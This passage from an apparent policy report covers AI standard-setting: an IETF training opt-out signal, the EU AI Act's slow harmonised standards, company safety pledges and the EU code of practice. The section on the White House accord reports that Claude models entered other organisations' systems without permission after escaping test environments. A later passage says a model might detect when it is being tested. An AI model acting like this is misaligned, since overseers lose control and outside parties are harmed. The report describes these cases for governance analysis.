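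Keller and Thomson opened the August draft with a note warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS". The second deadline passed that month without a finished text.

### Four companies go ahead with their own signal

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a different opt-out signal, written by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Each set of instructions in robots.txt normally starts with the name of the crawler it applies to. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* replaces that name with the name of a purpose, so one entry can refuse AI training by every company that honours the signal. According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), the signal's main advantage is that many existing crawlers could read it straight away.

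The signal is only an "individual draft", a document with no official status that anyone can send to the IETF, and people submit more than 1,000 of them a year. Cooper still thinks the signal could become the de facto standard whatever the working group decides, because the largest AI and search companies have promised to support it. MCP spread in much the same way, but its adopters mostly had to agree among themselves about how their products would connect. With the signal, AI companies have chosen which requests from publishers they will follow, without needing the publishers' consent.

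They also limited the signal to training, the less contentious half of the problem. It has no equivalent for search, even though, as Cooper points out, Google and Microsoft have almost the whole web search market between them. The companies will also interpret the signal differently. *One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Google will also treat it as a refusal of "grounding", in which its Gemini models consult web pages to answer questions, unless the publisher sets a separate control. Microsoft is retiring an older opt-out, and sites that rely on it will lose their protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

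In early November, just before the IETF's autumn meeting, Cooper reported that the group had made progress on its definition of training and had provisionally agreed on most of its definition of search. Uses after training were still contentious, and the group had not yet considered Kelley's draft. On 28 November, after the meeting, Phillips said the draft still had no formal status. Microsoft nevertheless plans to honour it from 1 February 2027, and Google from "early 2027".

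Kelley's draft borrows the working group's definition of AI training, as OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* acknowledges. An unfinished standard can affect what companies do if someone else uses the useful parts.

### Why a voluntary signal was hard to agree on

Money is part of the reason the preferences vocabulary is harder to agree on than MCP. Many of the choices in the vocabulary help publishers at the expense of AI companies, or the reverse, whereas most changes that made MCP connections easier helped everyone who used it. At the April meeting, participants said that AI systems which look up web pages while answering a question were replacing visits from search engines, and that small publishers were losing readers as a result. They also complained of "Frankenstein recipes", in which an AI system mangles a publisher's work and damages the publisher's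 reputation. If the vocabulary defines "search" to include AI summaries, a publisher can't refuse summaries without disappearing from search. If the definition excludes them, search companies may have to leave many publishers out of a product they want to promote.

The signal may also have legal effects. Cooper traces the group's origins partly to the negotiation of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to respect machine-readable preferences. At the November 2025 meeting, one participant argued that the European Commission would probably treat an IETF standard as binding through that code. Keller disputed that current EU law refers to the group's work or makes it mandatory. Even with this unsettled, participants had reason to argue over the wording because there was a fair chance it would be enforced.

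Publishers could also turn to courts and regulators. They were already suing AI companies over copyright, and the UK's competition regulator had ordered Google to give them a say over AI features in search, as Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* reports. Publishers who expected a better result from a court or regulator had less reason to accept a weak definition at the IETF. AI companies could keep operating under the existing robots.txt rules if the talks failed.

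Other participants spoke for the public. digitalmedusa argues in *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* that a broad opt-out could block translations, summaries and AI assistants that people depend on. Some people at the November 2025 meeting thought legislators, not engineers, should weigh publishers' interests against users'. I think they had a point, but the engineers couldn't have avoided the question, since any definition of "search" favours somebody.

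### What a specification can do for safety

A specification affects safety most through its defaults, meaning what software does when its developer makes no choice. If MCP required every server to identify the application asking for access, thousands of products would do it without anyone persuading their developers one by one. Rules on permissions could limit what an AI agent can do without asking its user. Rules on logging could ensure that investigators have a record after something goes wrong.

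Large customers can push in the same direction. In the foundation's launch announcement, Bloomberg's chief technology officer said the company would help develop MCP so that regulated financial firms could use it securely and legally. Changes made to meet one industry's legal duties can improve the protocol for other industries too.

A specification can't ensure that people use it safely. A developer can follow MCP exactly and still give an agent access to far more files than it needs, and a user can approve every request without reading it. MCP also covers only the connections between models and other software, not how a company trains a model or whether it should release one. The preferences vocabulary is weaker still, as Keller and Thomson state that it doesn't ensure that anyone follows a preference, and Phillips notes that publishers can't check whether AI companies honour the new signal.

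Someone who wants safer defaults has to act early, because a protocol can spread quickly. MCP went from release to more than 10,000 servers in about 13 months. Outsiders have a better chance of being heard in an open group such as the IETF. Advocates for disabled people helped to keep the catch-all category out of its draft, and the August version lets search engines translate excerpts or read them aloud. But if MCP had needed that kind of agreement before its release, developers would probably have settled on another protocol. Once a protocol is in wide use, it may be more useful to help with conformance tests like those MCP's maintainers are working on, which let customers see which products omit the security features.

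## Formal standards bodies and what changed when European law came to rely on them

Most formal standards have little to do with legislation. CEN and CENELEC, which write Europe's AI standards, have about 19,000 standards, and Hennessy and Mügge report that only about a fifth support EU laws. When a law relies on a standard, more people care about the wording, and the European Commission has to approve the standard. The standards for the EU AI Act have been very slow to arrive. CEN and CENELEC needed about 38 months to produce the first one, EN 18286, as long as the EU took to agree on the Act.

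### From proposal to publication

A project usually starts with a proposal from a national standards body, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). The other national bodies decide whether the subject deserves a standard and whether they can spare experts to work on it. The European Commission can also request a standard, after negotiating the scope with CEN and CENELEC.

A working group of experts then writes a draft, and the national bodies comment on it. Dealing with the comments can take longer than writing the draft. In December 2025 the group responsible for the European standard on AI risk management was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the work (*Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

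Once the draft is nearly ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through its national body without joining. The national bodies vote on the draft, the working group revises it, and the national bodies normally vote again on the final text before publication.

When a standard supports an EU law, the committee drafting it also adds a table, known as Annex Z, that links each clause to the legal requirement it covers. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard gives a company a presumption of conformity only after that reference is published. A company can show that it complies in some other way, but that usually takes more work and leaves more room for the authorities to disagree. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard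 even after the reference is published, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

### ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. An organisation that follows the standard sets a policy, makes particular people responsible for it, assesses the risks of its AI systems, and checks whether its controls work. The standard doesn't limit how dangerous a system may be. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it follows the standard, and then show the certificate to customers.

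Article 17 of the AI Act also requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system to have a documented quality management system. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose would have saved Europe a lot of work, and CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that let them adopt international standards with or without changes. But Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* records that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fully match the Act.

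The European Commission later explained that the two texts differ in their objective and in how they define "risk". ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects older applicants and none of them finds out. The company selling it may see little risk to its own objectives, but the applicants have suffered a harm the Act is meant to prevent. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to consider effects on individuals, but it leaves them a lot of freedom in how to respond.

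CEN and CENELEC wrote a new standard for Article 17 instead. They also put ISO/IEC 42001 out to enquiry in November 2025 for direct adoption as a European standard. Adoption would not give it a presumption of conformity with Article 17, so a company selling high-risk AI in Europe may follow one standard for its customers and another for the authorities.

### EN 18286, a standard written for the AI Act

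EN 18286 describes how providers of high-risk AI can set up and maintain the quality management system that Article 17 requires. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the standard's subjects include governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle. A company that sells software for screening job applications, for example, needs written procedures for testing the software and approving changes to it.

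Good procedures don't guarantee a good product, so a provider that follows EN 18286 still has to show that its system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The new standard deals with several of these subjects, but only as part of how a company organises its work.

| Date | Step |
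|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI, due in April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and moves the deadline to August 2025 |
| 30 October 2025 | BSI issues the draft of EN 18286 for public comment |
| 22 January 2026 | The public enquiry closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites it |

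The dates of the requests come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The enquiry's start date comes from BSI's *BS EN 18286 Artificial intelligence* (2025), and the last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

EN 18286 took about 38 months from request to adoption. The AI Act also took 38 months, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its signature in June 2024. The standard waited another three months after adoption to be cited, for a total of 41 months.

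This comparison has other problems. The Commission made its request more than a year before the Act was final, so the committee started work on a standard for a law whose text could still change. Adoption took 24 months counting from the Act's publication in July 2024. But the Act has 113 articles, and EN 18286 covers one of them. It was also the first of the requested standards to be ready, so the average time will be longer. I don't think the figures show that standards are generally harder to agree on than laws, but they don't support the view that standards are much quicker.

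The EU proposed and passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, in less time than EN 18286 took to get from public enquiry to adoption. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU (2026) followed on 29 June. The final regulation is dated 8 July, four days before the adoption of EN 18286. Lawmakers had a strong incentive to hurry, because the duties they wanted to postpone would otherwise have started in August.

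### The standards that are still missing

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, and EN 18286 deals with one. In October 2026 the others were still in development. The table shows the stage each had reached in December 2025, according to ETUC.

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | The group was reviewing requests for changes |
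| Data quality | 10 | The group had yet to produce a working draft |
| Bias | 10 | The group had yet to produce a working draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | Enquiry planned for January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | The group was rewriting its draft after a Commission review |
| Conformity assessment (how to check that a system complies) | 43 | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |

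*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, shows that by July 2026 the committee had changed its plans and split logging, transparency and human oversight into three drafts.

People close to the work explain the delays differently. Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that the main cause was a shortage of technical expertise. Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delays to the complexity of the request and the difficulty of getting a large, varied committee to agree. He adds that the Commission wanted standards on subjects where no established good practice existed. If engineers don't agree on how to measure bias in a hiring tool, for example, an expert can't simply write down the method they use.

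Novelty can't be the whole explanation, though. Smith also describes a revision of a European cement standard that took more than a decade. Standards for medical devices and for the cybersecurity of radio equipment were late as well. The procedure was already slow before the AI standards, and their subject would have been difficult under any procedure.

The same committee has worked faster when less depended on the result. It had published 18 documents by July 2026, and only one of them, EN 18286, had been cited under the AI Act by October. The rest include technical reports, which give information rather than requirements. The difference in speed fits the claim that legal force makes agreement harder, though some of it must come from the type of document. A report surveying ways to reduce AI's environmental impact would be easier to write than a test for bias even if no law mentioned either.

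### Who takes part in JTC 21

The committee behind these documents is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Hennessy and Mügge put its membership at over 1,000 experts, more than any other CEN-CENELEC committee. Far fewer attend any given meeting. ETUC counted about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, along with observers from Japan and Canada.

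Nobody publishes a full list of who these experts work for. The committee's internet platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. In March 2025 a task group surveyed the members and found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, had complained that big technology companies dominated the work, and the Commission cited the survey result in its answer.

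The survey doesn't settle the argument. Companies could be a minority of the members and still do most of the drafting, because they can pay people to attend every meeting. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the campaigners want consultants to name their clients. The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to have a large role. Turning legal requirements into specifications takes engineering knowledge, and companies are the main users of those specifications.

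Smaller interests have some formal protection in Europe. EU law provides for four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, and the EU helps to pay for them. Small Business Standards chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation, ECOS, mostly just follows the work. At international level these organisations have no right to a seat, and Hennessy and Mügge note that some ISO and IEC committees have turned away three of them.

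### The decision to skip a vote

In October 2025, after both of the Commission's deadlines had passed, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts who were already active and have it finish six of the most delayed drafts. The regular working groups see each draft "for information and final comments" before it goes to public enquiry. If the national bodies approve it at that stage, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a second vote.

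The boards wanted the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the measures as exceptional and temporary. It points out that the public enquiry remains open to everyone and that the two bodies consulted the four stakeholder organisations first.

A small group should be able to write faster. If each person needs ten minutes to discuss a disputed definition, 30 people take five hours and six people take one. But most members then see the draft only after its structure is fixed, and changing the structure takes a much stronger objection than changing a sentence.

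When a draft passes at the enquiry stage and the second vote is skipped, CEN and CENELEC will leave any comments for the next version of the standard. If a consumer group pointed out a real gap in the test for human oversight, the Commission could still cite the standard with the gap in it, and companies would have a presumption of conformity while the committee worked on the correction. JTC 21 is supposed to start on the next version straight after publication, but given its record so far, the gap could last for years.

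Waiting for better standards was also bad for safety. Without standards, providers have less guidance on what the Act requires, and lawmakers have a reason to delay it. A standard with small flaws in 2026 might have done more good than a better one in 2028, but a committee in a hurry would struggle to tell whether the flaws were small.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that harmonised standards have legal effects, so the Commission should make sure the public can see who writes them. It wanted the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes published, and the interests on the committee better balanced. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025.

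CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose rules keep most of the process confidential, and working documents stay within the participating bodies. Under the code of conduct, participants who pass on information that isn't in the official minutes must not reveal another person's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission accepted in its reply to the Ombudsman that it must disclose standards that have become part of EU law, as the EU's highest court has ruled. But it argued that this duty doesn't extend to drafts, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It also thought that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

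This may be legally right, but it gives the public access too late, because people can influence a standard only while it is a draft. The public enquiry partly solves this by letting anyone comment on the draft, though it doesn't reveal who asked for a particular clause or what the committee rejected.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption of* (2026) found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested several ways to do so. CEN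 and CENELEC don't have to follow these suggestions, since the Ombudsman's authority covers EU institutions.

### How the Commission steers private standard-setters

Once CEN and CENELEC have accepted a request, the Commission has no formal right to decide the technical content, but it still has a good deal of influence. Hennessy and Mügge divide its methods of influence into hard ones, which rest on law, and soft ones, such as persuasion, funding and setting the agenda.

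ETSI, the telecommunications standards institute, is one of three European bodies that EU law authorises to write harmonised standards. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinational companies had acquired more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing all stakeholders, and it threatened to revise the law if the standards bodies didn't change their procedures. An amendment that year assigned decisions on standards requested by the Commission to national standards bodies.

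Funding is a softer method. The EU and four neighbouring countries help to fund all three bodies, and their contribution to ETSI fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. The cut shows that the Commission could use funding as pressure, but Hennessy and Mügge found no public explanation for it, so it is unclear whether the Commission did so here.

The Commission influences JTC 21 mostly through expertise. Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers and explain to the experts what the Act requires. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft the committee had. They found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together. The Commission has since decided to assess each requested standard before it goes to public enquiry, rather than only at the end. The drafters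 of the cybersecurity standard rewrote it because of the Commission's review.

Formally, the Commission observes the drafting and then approves or rejects the result. But it effectively has a veto during the drafting too, because experts who know that it can refuse to cite their standard have good reason to accept its comments. Its early reviews probably save time overall, since a rejection after the final vote would send the committee back to the beginning, but the experts then have to satisfy the Commission as well as each other.

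Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to bypass the committee and write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered something unsuitable. Writing its own specifications would require the same scarce experts and would upset the organisations it depends on in many other industries.

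A Commission policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that people win arguments in these committees through knowledge rather than political pressure. An official could be expected to say this, and the study relies on ten off-the-record interviews that other researchers can't check, but the claim fits the other evidence. If expertise is scarce, other members will find it hard to ignore someone who brings a workable method for testing robustness.

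### When experts can't agree on what is safe

A member of JTC 21 has argued that disagreement among experts is less of a problem for safety than it looks. If experts can't agree on any method for showing that a certain kind of AI system is safe enough, the standard won't contain one, and a company can't use the standard to show that such a system complies. If the law requires compliance before sale, the company may have to keep the system off the European market. On this view, the worst systems are the easiest to deal with, because experts will quickly agree that they have no way to verify them.

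The rules on radio equipment give the argument some support. Smith reports that before harmonised standards existed for certain cybersecurity duties, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by an outside body, because they couldn't assess their own products without the standards. The lack of agreement led to more scrutiny, at least until the EU recognised the standards in 2025.

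A missing standard has weaker effects under the AI Act. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can still try to show compliance in other ways. The committee member concedes this, but expects experts to scrutinise those ways too. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and education, the provider assesses the system itself. Biometric systems are the main exception, because their providers need an outside assessor if they haven't applied harmonised standards. A company confident about its hiring tool could therefore put it on the market without waiting for JTC 21's standards.

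With most of the standards missing, the EU postponed the duties in 2026, which is a bigger problem for the argument. *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, gives the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The delay was 16 months for uses such as hiring and a year for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Banks were among those pleased with the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). The experts' failure to finish therefore temporarily spared companies these duties, rather than leaving them without an easy way to comply.

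Under the Commission's November 2025 proposal, the duties would have started only when standards or other support was available, with fixed dates as a backstop. Anyone able to slow down JTC 21 could then have delayed the law too. The final regulation uses only fixed dates, so delaying the standards does not automatically delay the law. Companies that dislike the Act can still hope that lawmakers will postpone it again if standards are missing.

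I think the argument works for a gap within a finished standard but not for a missing standard. If JTC 21 had published a complete standard on risk management that lacked an accepted method for one unusual technique, only the few companies using that technique would have had reason to complain, and it's hard to imagine the EU changing its law for them. But the whole standard was missing, which affected every provider of high-risk AI, so the companies asking for a delay had a large coalition and a reasonable case.

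### China's labelling standard

In China, the government sets the timing of standards rather than leaving it to a committee. Hennessy and Mügge note that China was one of the first countries to adopt binding rules for particular uses of AI, including content generation. Its authorities consulted on a national standard for labelling AI-generated content in September 2024, and the standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025.

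The standard is mandatory, so it counts as a technical regulation in trade law. It requires both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's metadata that software can read. Separate government rules, which took effect on the same day, make online services responsible for applying the labels. Companies could comment on the draft but could not vote to block it.

The labelling rules went from public draft to binding duty in about a year. EN 18286 went from public draft to citation in about the same time, but companies don't have to follow it, and the duty it supports won't start until December 2027 at the earliest. That duty is late partly because the other standards are late, and they cover harder subjects than labelling. Engineers already know how to put a notice on a video or add a line to its metadata, but they still disagree about how to measure whether a hiring tool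 is fair. A government order can settle where a label goes, but not how to measure fairness when nobody has invented a test for it. Government control also has a drawback for people outside the government. European campaigners can complain to an ombudsman about a closed committee and get an answer, even if it isn't the one they wanted.

### How much standards can do for safety

So far, formal standards do little about the most severe risks from frontier models, such as help with building biological weapons. None of the major standards in Luxembourg's July 2026 list specifically addresses these risks. The closest is ISO/IEC TS 25568, on risks in generative AI systems, which was still in development and will offer guidance rather than requirements.

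The AI Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, and developers that followed them would get a presumption of conformity. But by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any and was directing developers to a code of practice instead. If it made a request today and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the Official Journal would cite the first standard in about May 2030, by which time developers will have replaced today's models several times.

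Asking sooner wouldn't necessarily have helped. When the Commission assesses a harmonised standard, it checks that the requirements leave no room for arbitrary choices and that other people can reproduce the tests. That is sensible for a radio, but no accepted test can show that a frontier model will behave safely outside the laboratory, particularly if the model can detect when it is being tested. If a committee settled on a weak test because it was the only reproducible one, developers that passed it would gain a presumption of conformity, and regulators would find it harder to act against them. An ordinary voluntary standard with the same weakness would do less damage because it wouldn't give developers that presumption.

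Some useful measures are easier to standardise. ISO and IEC are working on a common set of data for reporting AI incidents, and on standards for AI logging and testing. Investigators could use consistent logs after a serious failure, whether it involved a hiring tool or a frontier model. The high-risk rules can also affect frontier models indirectly, because a company that builds a high-risk product on top of one has to show that the product meets the Act's requirements.

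For someone with the right technical background, these committees may be easier to influence than their size suggests. In December 2025 the group working on data quality was asking for more contributions. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, sends people to JTC 21 as members of national delegations, and other organisations can do the same if a national body will appoint their experts. Commenting during a public enquiry takes days rather than years, but under the October 2025 procedure the committee may not deal with the comment until the next version of the standard.

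## Company commitments and codes of practice

AI developers' own promises cover the most severe AI risks in far more detail than formal standards do, and companies have usually made them within months rather than years. One reason is that fewer people have to agree. A single company can write a safety framework, and six companies were enough for the accord the White House announced in September 2026. More than 1,000 participants contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but none had a vote. The weakness of these texts is that a company can refuse to sign or change its mind later.

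### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic released an early safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mainly of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone produce a biological weapon, Anthropic would add stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters). The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards couldn't keep up.

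On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) also said it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

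Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security levels alone. It cited a report from RAND, a research organisation, finding that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. If one leading developer stopped training its models because it couldn't meet that standard, competitors could keep training theirs, and the public would still face the risk from those models.

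That is a good reason not to have made an unconditional promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its word. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made those commitments. Even if he is right, withdrawing the promise makes the company's next promise less believable.

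A study of compliance might not count this as a broken promise. Anthropic says it changed the policy before its models reached the levels with the hardest requirements, so it avoided choosing between pausing and breaking its word. The commitments it kept were cheaper. In May 2025 it introduced safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, including software that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It describes the cost of these safeguards as reasonable.

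The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also replaces some hard commitments with public goals. One goal was to build an internal method, at least as effective as paying outsiders, for finding ways around the chemical and biological safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Companies can evidently still get work done under public goals, though Anthropic chose this one, ran the comparison and graded the result.

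Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February, most recently on 8 July. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company that can revise its rules this quickly can correct a bad threshold in weeks, which a standards committee can't do. But outsiders have to keep checking what the company still promises, though Anthropic makes this easier by publishing a marked-up copy with each revision.

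Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had also delayed training. A developer can therefore slow down without having promised to. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, so a competitor considering the same step can't rely on it to last.

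### The Seoul commitments

Governments have tried to get similar promises from many companies at once. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the UK. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say at what level a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

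The Seoul text was strongly worded, but each company set its own thresholds and nobody was responsible for checking them. Several signatories missed the Paris deadline. Two years after Seoul, Anthropic still dropped its own promise to pause.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is shorter and has fewer signatories. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The White House now lists SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Seoul commitments but not the accord.

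*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

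The accord also asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

The original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

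| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to check that its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Set its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent board members review whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

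It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but the companies haven't agreed on a date by which the auditors must finish. An auditor who starts on 31 December will have a month before the board committee is due to meet, so there may be little audit evidence for the first review. None of the dated pledges requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

The January standards may also demand little of companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards", which means that each company sets the minimum for its own controls and could meet the deadline with a low one. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work on shared standards, so a common minimum may emerge later.

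Much will depend on what the auditors can see. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. An auditor with that access could compare what staff do with what the company's documents describe, while one who receives only the documents could miss a safeguard that staff routinely switch off. In the next two months, people outside the companies would probably do better to press for terms of access than for another broad principle.

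### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The best evidence on whether companies keep such pledges comes from an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scores all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

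The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. Five of the six companies that later signed the 2026 accord averaged 71%. The sixth, xAI, had not signed in 2023.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, for agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

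A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. For most of the commitments, companies had never promised to publish any evidence. A company may also have good security reasons for not describing how it protects its model weights.

Other scores may be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them don't make models that produce either. Every company reported what its models can do, which it would want to do anyway to attract customers. The study can't separate what companies did because of the pledges from what they would have done without them.

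Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for creating no way to monitor the pledges. They recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they have done. The 2026 accord partly solves this problem by bringing in outside auditors, but the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

Governments aren't well prepared to do the checking themselves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in setting up institutions but weaker in verification, compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

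### How the EU Code of Practice was written

Late in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, lawmakers added duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning severe risks that could spread widely. The Act left most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, due by 2 May 2025.

The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI on 30 September 2024. Participants included AI developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

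The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and invited comments on each. A participant who disliked a clause had to persuade the chairs, much as an objector does at the IETF, but the chairs didn't need even rough consensus, so participants couldn't hold up the text by refusing to agree. Large developers had an advantage because the chairs held separate workshops with them. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this, as it had about the committee writing Europe's AI standards.

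The rules on severe risks changed between drafts. The first draft listed six types: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft required developers to assess four of them. It dropped automated research as a separate category and moved discrimination, along with other threats to fundamental rights, to a list of risks that developers could consider. Civil society groups objected. The final text keeps the four compulsory risks but also requires developers to look systematically for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

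The chairs also cut the number of commitments on systemic risk from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final version, partly by merging some of them. Outside evaluators must test a model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers that don't want outside testing a reason not to search hard.

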